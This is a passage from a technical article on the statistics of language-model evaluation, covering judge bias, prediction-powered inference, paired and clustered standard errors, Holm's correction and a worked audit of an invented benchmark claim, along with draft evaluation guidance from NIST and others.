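The savings in the Chatbot Arena test were much smaller. Chen, Lu and colleagues report average interval widths of 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and two equivalent methods, and 35 to 44 points for plain PPI. They present this as a success because the intervals contained the voters' win rate about as often as they should and were about a third as wide as those from Rogan-Gladen. But the usual formula, applied to the 41 to 49 votes alone, gives a 90% interval only 23 to 26 points wide, so the hundreds of extra verdicts apparently added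 little or nothing. This is because the judges agreed with voters on only about 56% to 73% of comparisons, a range implied by the reported error rates.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, which was about 10 points too high.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can beat the 1 − ρ² limit when it has a random sample of labels and a judge that answers yes or no. They also showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

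Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help identify the wrong answers. A more careful judge that misjudges 10% of the answers makes as many mistakes as the model it checks.

A judge with high agreement can also have a large bias. With 85% agreement, its score can be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could reverse two models that are almost 30 points apart. Guaranteeing the right order for a 2-point gap would take more than 99% agreement on both models. This worst case is rare with real judges, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

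Scoring models against a judge's own answers can rank the best model last. This can happen in a quite natural case, where several models correctly answer every question that the judge does. Any further question a model gets right is one the judge got wrong, so it counts as an error. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, the order of the top ten models changed considerably, even though 79% of those answers were correct.

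In experiments on MMLU with yes-or-no verdicts, judges cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then cut the labels needed by slightly more than half when judging Llama 3 70B, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit doesn't apply equally to every win rate. In an even match, the "success" rate is 50%, and a judge with 85% agreement is well above that. For such a judge, the table gives 510 labels instead of 1,000, just over half. This fits the MT-Bench results, where GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never passed it. Today's best judges are far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter models in many post-training papers, so larger savings are possible when they judge those models. Larger savings are also possible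 on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Some researchers try to do without human labels by combining judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reliability value for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula. In the paper's simulations, treating judges as equally reliable when they weren't made the confidence intervals miss the models' true strengths more often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around the wrong values. The paper's method avoids this, but it measures each judge against the ranking that the judges jointly produce, so a preference shared by all of them would look like reliability.

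### Good overall agreement, poor choices

Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. A high correlation can hide the judge's failure to tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Suppose the reference scores are 90 and 80 for two answers to an easy prompt, and 30 and 20 for two answers to a hard one. If the judge gives the first pair 80 and 90 and the second pair 20 and 30, the correlation is 0.95, but the judge prefers the worse answer to both prompts.

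*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Landesberg treats the reference scores as a stand-in for true quality, so the study did not test GPT-5 against fresh human labels.

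Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores, so agreeing on which prompts got good answers was enough to give the two a decent overall correlation. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

Landesberg tried five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
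|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A judge's validation score also depends on the test answers. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at separating answers of similar quality. Researchers should therefore use answers of similar quality to validate a judge that will compare a new model with its control.

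Asking the judge to choose between two answers, rather than score them, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of these pairs were easy, which inflates both methods' results. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test that had four answers per prompt and took cost into account.

Landesberg accepts that overall measures can be suitable for ranking whole models, because errors on single prompts partly average out. But a win rate is built from choices between answers to the same prompt, so weak judgment in those choices pulls the measured rate toward 50%. When GPT-5 scored two similar answers separately, the better one got the higher score 55.2% of the time, counting ties as half. If its errors were balanced, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as about 51%, and distinguishing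 that from an even match would take a great many prompts.

### When the labellers disagree

The corrections above treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance, but on Chatbot Arena each label is one visitor's vote. GPT-5.2 may have matched so few votes on Claude and Qwen3-235B partly because another visitor would have voted differently.

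Disagreement also limits how many labels a judge can save. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties. If a share q of people prefers one of the answers, two of them agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 0.81 when q is about 0.89. So even a judge that always knew the majority's choice would match a single person's label at most 89% of the time. In an even match, PPI++ could then save at most 62% of the labels.

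Like rerunning a judge, collecting several labels per prompt usually gives a less precise win rate than spreading the same number of labels over more prompts. With 81% agreement, one label on each of 600 prompts gives a standard error of 2.0 points, while three labels on each of 200 prompts give about 3.1. Repeated labels on a small set of prompts are still needed to measure how much the labellers disagree.

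Labelling mistakes are a different problem from differences in taste. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when labels contain errors, a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity describe how well it agrees with the labeller, not how often it is correct. Suppose two models each truly win half of their comparisons, the judge is always right, and the labellers are wrong on a random 10% of the comparisons. The judge's measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 0.9, although the true values are 1.

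Researchers can correct for labellers' errors if they know the error rates and if people and the judge make their mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful for long, fluent answers, in which people and judges can overlook the same factual errors. Shared mistakes make the judge look more accurate than it is, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) leaves them in the corrected win rate. To remove them, researchers need labellers who check the facts before choosing an answer.

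## What the cases share, and a claimed gain taken through the controls

In all eight cases, a score or win rate changed while the model stayed the same. The table gives one example from each case, and two from the work on reasoning models.

| Case | What changed | How the number moved | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU in 2023 | The prompt and the marking rule | LLaMA-65B: 63.6% → 48.8% | Run both models in one harness and read some answers marked wrong |
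| Leaderboard averages | Raw scores became rescaled scores | GPQA gap between two versions of Llama 3 70B: 11 → 15 points | Show the change on every test and try another averaging rule |
| Vicuna | The order of the two answers | Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT: 51.3% → 23.8% | Judge every pair in both orders |
| AlpacaEval | A request for short or detailed answers | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: 22.9% → 64.3% | Compare answers at equal length |
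| Arena-Hard | The tone of the same answers | A sarcastic tone cost 96% of the score, one false fact 13% | Test the same checkpoint on questions with known answers |
| GPT-4's retirement | The judge | One model's MT-Bench score: 7.5 → 6.2 | Score both models with the same judge, then with another |
| AIME 2024 | The seed | Standard deviation of up to 8.9 points between runs | Average at least ten runs |
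| MATH-500 | The evaluation of the control model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 49.4% → 64.3% | Measure the control model again |
| Human labels | An answer key replaced the judge | Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology: −12.7 → +4.8 points | Label a random sample of both models' answers |

The sizes aren't comparable from row to row, and some, such as the one for sarcastic rewriting, are extremes. But most are much larger than the gains that post-training papers report.

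As with a hard prompt, a change that lowers the new model's and the control model's scores by the same number of points does not affect the gap between them. But post-training often changes the format, length and tone of a model's answers, so a rule or judge that is sensitive to those things will probably affect the two models' scores differently.

### Errors that more data shrinks

More data reduces errors that come from chance. It does nothing about an error that pushes every measurement the same way. For a win rate,

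expected squared error = bias² + (variance of one verdict / number of prompts)

Suppose people like two models equally, but the judge's bias toward headings gives the new one a 55% win rate. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 50.6% to 59.4%, so a careful reader might still suspect chance. With 50,000 prompts, it runs from 54.6% to 55.4%, and the reader becomes almost certain that people prefer the new model, even though they like both equally.

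| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Randomness in the model's answers | More answers to each question |
| The choice of questions | More questions |
| The choice of prompt | More prompts |
| Luck in training | More training runs |
| A marking rule that misses correct answers | A better rule |
| A judge that favours length or style | Answers of equal length, human labels |
| A control score that is too low | A new measurement with proper settings |
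| Contamination | New questions |

The errors in the top four rows average out, but each needs a different kind of data. In an example NIST gives from BBH, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results on any one question were fairly consistent from run to run, but some questions were much harder than others. On the arguments, results on each question varied more between runs. Rerunning the test would therefore help more with the arguments, and adding questions would help more with the tables.

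Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, which Miller advises against. In the earlier example, the model's chance of being right was spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, and reruns could remove two thirds of the variance. If the questions are true-or-false, the same model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest. The total variance is unchanged, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so reruns can't reduce it.

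### Comparing two models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, hard questions lower both scores and easy ones raise both. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by looking only at the differences. Suppose a control model scores 70% on 1,000 questions and a new model scores 72%:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control model right | 660 | 40 |
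| Control model wrong | 60 | 240 |

The models got the same result on 900 questions, which don't help to separate them. The new model won 60 of the others and lost 40. If W is the number won, L the number lost and n the total, the standard error of the gain is

√(W + L − (W − L)²/n) / n = √(100 − 0.4) / 1000

or about 1.0 point. An evaluator who ignores the pairing would combine the standard errors of the two scores and get 2.0 points. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.04 to 3.96 points with the pairing and −2.0 to 6.0 without it.

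Even the paired result is borderline. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, while the interval just excludes zero. The scores alone aren't enough to judge the gain either. If the higher-scoring model had won 150 questions and lost 130, the scores would still be 72% and 70%, but the standard error would be 1.7 points.

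Readers can't see W and L in most papers. Miller therefore recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions, which is enough to work out the paired error:

paired error² = error A² + error B² − 2 × correlation × error A × error B

In the example the correlation is 0.76. At 0.5, the paired error would be 1.4 points.

Miller's illustration compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the MATH benchmark and trails by 3.1 on a programming test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. Only the MATH gap is statistically significant, although it is the smallest of the three and Dreadnought seems better overall. MATH has 5,000 questions, the programming test has 164, and the multilingual test repeats 250 problems in several languages.

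The same arithmetic shows how large a test has to be. To detect a true gain of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs about

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

independent questions, where v is the variance of the difference on one question. With Miller's example value of 1/9 for v, a 3-point gain needs about 970 questions, a 2-point gain 2,200 and a 1-point gain 8,700. A 1,000-question test like the one above would detect a true 2-point gain only about half the time.

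If a benchmark has too few questions, collecting more answers per question makes smaller gains detectable, up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Clustered questions and small tests

These formulas treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 200 reading passages with five questions each, and the new model wins or loses whole passages at a time. Its 60 wins are then 12 passages and its 40 losses are 8. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each passage before squaring them:

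√(Σ (sum of deviations in a cluster)²) / n

This gives 2.2 points instead of 1.0, so the 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. A lead of 12 passages to 8 would be weak evidence of improvement.

Real tests fall in between. Using Anthropic models, Miller found a standard error on the multilingual test of 0.86 points without clustering and 1.62 with it. By that measure, the test's 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school exams, clustering raised the error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

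Repeated answers to the same question also form clusters. Sampling 64 answers to each of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 gives 1,920 answers. Treating them as independent questions would give DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B a standard error of about 1.0 point, but the standard error for similar competition problems is about 6.7 points.

The usual error bar is unreliable on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results for models whose true accuracy they knew. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

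The failure is easiest to see at the extremes. A model that solves all 30 AIME questions has a standard error of zero by the usual formula, as if its next 30 answers were certain to be right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. For 9 out of 30, it runs from 17% to 48%, while the usual formula gives 14% to 46%.

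The difference is modest at 100 questions, where the usual interval misses the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The simulation also favoured the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because they assumed the same even spread of accuracies that generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues removed that match, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. For clustered questions on a small test, even Miller's correction gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every test size.

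### Many models and many tests

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single comparison. A paper that tests a new method on six benchmarks separately has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the method does nothing and the tests are independent. Fifteen equally good models form 105 pairs, and about five of those pairs would appear to differ.

Holm's correction deals with this by making the threshold stricter. With six tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. If it is, the next smallest must be below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails.

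Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, used this correction to put intervals around ranks. A model's best possible rank depends on how many models are significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank on how many are significantly worse. They applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt.

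How clearly the models differed depended on what counted as one piece of evidence. When every combination of question and prompt counted separately, the models were clearly distinguishable, but that analysis applies only to these exact questions and prompts. To predict results on new subjects, the right choice is to count each subject as one piece of evidence. The intervals then overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth from the top. Counting prompts instead of subjects gave narrow intervals again, even with only 57 of the prompts, so more of the uncertainty came from the subjects than from the prompts.

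This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments on prompt wording. Neuhof and Benjamini averaged over thousands of questions, which evens out much of the effect of any one prompt, but a paper that tests one benchmark with one prompt can't average out that effect. Their subject-level result also depends on MMLU's subjects resembling a random sample of possible subjects, although the test's creators chose them.

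A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and testing whether the gain exceeds it. With that margin and a standard error of 1.0 point, a model must be about 3.6 points ahead to pass. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, also use 2 points as the smallest meaningful difference. In both papers, the researchers chose this figure rather than finding it empirically. Several small gains can also add up to something useful.

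Qian and colleagues also measured how well 15 benchmarks agree on the order of 11 models. AIME 2024 had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with four other mathematics tests, so it ranked about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order as they did. OmniMath, a larger set of competition problems, reached 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Some of AIME's disagreement is probably noise from having only 30 questions. Whether or not the disagreement is noise, a new method can easily gain on one mathematics test and not on another.

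### An invented claim, step by step

A hypothetical paper reports an average gain of 1.2 points on six benchmarks and a rise in win rate against a fixed reference model from 38% to 44%. The new model's answers are longer than the control model's. The six changes are +6.0 on a mathematics test and +0.5, +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.3 on the others. The mathematics test has 500 questions, the other tests have 1,000 each, and the win rate comes from 800 prompts.

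The first step is to check the control model's score, because a mistake there affects every later number. An evaluator runs both models through the same harness, with settings tuned for each model on other questions. If the control model scores its reported 52% on the mathematics test, the 6-point gain stands. If it scores 56%, the gain shrinks to 2 points and the average gain to 0.5.

Checking the changes on the six tests requires no new experiment. Without the mathematics test, the average gain is 0.24 points. If the other five tests each have a paired standard error of 1.0 point, their average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the true gain on them could easily be zero.

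If we treat the six tests as a sample of possible tests, as Neuhof and Benjamini treat subjects, the average gain of 1.2 points has a 95% interval of −1.3 to 3.7. This interval includes zero, so the tests don't support the claim of a general improvement. They would have supported it if all six had risen by about 1.2 points. That leaves a claim about mathematics and a separate one about the win rate.

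Next, someone reads the mathematics answers. Suppose the new model alone got 70 questions right, and the control model alone got another 40 right. If the control model had also reached the correct number on 25 of those 70, but put it in a sentence that the scoring program couldn't read, the true count is 45 to 40. The gain is then 1 point, and the new model has mostly learned a format. If the program graded nearly all 110 questions accurately, the next step is the statistical test.

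With 70 won and 40 lost, the paired standard error is 2.1 points and the p-value is about 0.005, which is below Holm's threshold for six tests. A count of 130 to 100 would also be a 6-point gain, but its p-value of just under 0.05 would be above the threshold.

A significant result could still depend on the prompt or on leaked questions. To check, the evaluators can draw each question's prompt at random from a set of paraphrases, then test both models on problems written after the training data was collected. A gain of 5 points on 500 new problems would strongly support the claimed improvement, while a gain of half a point would suggest that the method helped the model recall the old test or that it suits that test's style.

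Suppose the new model turned 124 of the control model's losses into wins and 76 of the control's wins into losses. The 6-point rise in win rate then has a paired standard error of 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the judge's biases plausibly could.

Comparing the two models directly, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, removes the reference model from the comparison. If one model wins 44% of the time against the reference model and the other wins 38%, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the first will beat the second on about 56% of prompts. A result near 56% would support the claim, while one near 50% would mean that the gain depended on the choice of opponent.

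The next control is to compare answers of equal length. If the new model still wins about 55% of direct comparisons, it has improved in some way other than length. If it wins 50%, length explains the gain, and the result shows only that the judge prefers the longer answers. A win rate in between is quite likely, since most of the raw gain remained in the length-matched tests of Tülu 2.

If the gain is real, people and a judge from another model family should also favour the new model. Detecting a 56% preference takes about 430 human labels, by the same calculation that gave 617 comparisons for a 55% preference. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time might reduce that to 220. If people prefer the new model on 49% of a random sample of prompts while the judge prefers it on 56% of the same prompts, the judge's bias accounts for the claimed gain.

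All of this evidence comes from one trained model. To attribute the gain to the method, the researchers have to retrain both versions with new seeds. Gains of 6.0, 5.1 and 6.8 points on the mathematics test would support the method. If the gains were instead 6.0, 0.9 and −1.2, they would average 1.9 points with a standard error of 2.1, and the published model probably had a lucky seed.

A paper that passed every step after the second could report that the method raises this starting model's scores by about 6 points on this type of mathematics problem, and that people prefer the resulting model's answers slightly more often. That is a respectable result, but narrower than an average gain on six benchmarks suggests.

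### What papers report and what guidance asks for

Few benchmark papers give readers enough information for such an audit. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of papers used statistical tests, and only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. While 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

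The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced a benchmark. It doesn't show how often papers about training methods test their gains, or whether practice has improved since. The reviewers also had to make judgment calls. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a sample of 46 papers that two of them read.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and tried it on GSM8K. The benchmark did well on definition, and its creators had compared models over several runs and reported standard deviations. But they hadn't analysed the models' errors or kept a secret set of questions. GSM8K scores are often cited as evidence of reasoning, but they also depend on reading comprehension and arithmetic.

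In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations and asked for comments by the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

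The draft also suggests publishing results for individual questions, which would let outsiders run paired tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes this advice and argues for going further. The draft presents the number of runs as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in their own tests of 14 models. They point out that two models with the same average can behave very differently if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

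*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed advice on judges. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a judge against human labels on a representative sample, and says they may combine several judges or use prediction-powered inference. It also advises them to record the model's version, provider and settings, and to investigate when a score differs substantially from the developer's. The network also describes preregistration, in which researchers settle their methods and aims before collecting data. This would stop anyone from choosing the averaging rule or the checkpoint after seeing the results.

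One of the network's recommendations is hard to follow on small tests. To keep prompt tuning from inflating the final score, it suggests that evaluators start by using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and only 20% to 30% for the reported result. A 500-question test would then have at most 150 questions for the reported result. If the two models differ on a tenth of them, the paired standard error is 2.6 points, too large to confirm a 2-point gain. AIME 2024 would have at most nine questions for the reported result. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. Evaluators can avoid the problem by tuning on one test and reporting results from another.

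For win rates, Ayyagari proposes rerunning the judge at least five times, publishing the flip rate, reporting results from more than one judge, and stating which neighbouring ranks the test can't separate. The last two seem the most useful, because the choice of judge and prompts affected the results more in those experiments than rerunning the same judge did.

NIST has also begun to test models on data that developers can't see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping the data hidden guards against contamination, but the program starts with models that process images as well as text, so it won't settle many disputes about text-only post-training soon.

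### What the controls cost

Several of the checks in the invented audit take little time or money. Anyone with the results for each question can list the six changes, run the paired test and apply Holm's correction in a few minutes. Reading 110 mathematics answers takes an afternoon. Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of verdicts, but a full AlpacaEval run costs less than $10.

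New questions, human labels and repeated training cost much more. A training run in the GAW-PO experiments takes about 40 hours on one GPU, so two more runs each for the new method and the older one would add 160 hours. Repeating runs is manageable for a 7-billion-parameter model but could be too expensive for a very large one. The network recommends small trial runs before full ones but does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

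One answer is to put the easier checks early, as the invented audit does, because a claim that fails them doesn't need the harder ones. In the example, listing the changes was enough to reject the claim of general improvement.

Halving the claimed gain quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. By Miller's example, a half-point gain needs about 35,000 independent questions, more than twice as many as MMLU has. The marking rule and the control model's settings would also have to be fair to within a fraction of a point, and adding questions doesn't guarantee that. It usually makes more sense to report such a small gain as tentative than to try to confirm it, though a company about to replace a model used by millions of people might reasonably decide to confirm it.

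### When the gain is very large

The largest changes in recent years can be seen without this precision. Epoch AI's FrontierMath had about 300 problems when Bowyer and colleagues described it, with fewer than three in some categories. The technology news site QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of it in September 2026.

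Even if the tier had only 40 problems, the standard error of that difference would be about 4 points, and the rise is more than 92 points, larger than any of the shifts in the table of cases. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the two scores come from different versions of the test. But to explain even half of it, the revision would have had to turn about 46% of the problems from ones the best model of 2025 failed into ones it could solve. Running that model on the revised version would show how much the revision contributed.

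The rise doesn't show which change in training, computing power or tools was responsible. It also leaves little room for the test to separate the best models. On a tier of 40 problems, the gap between 95% and 97.5% is one problem.
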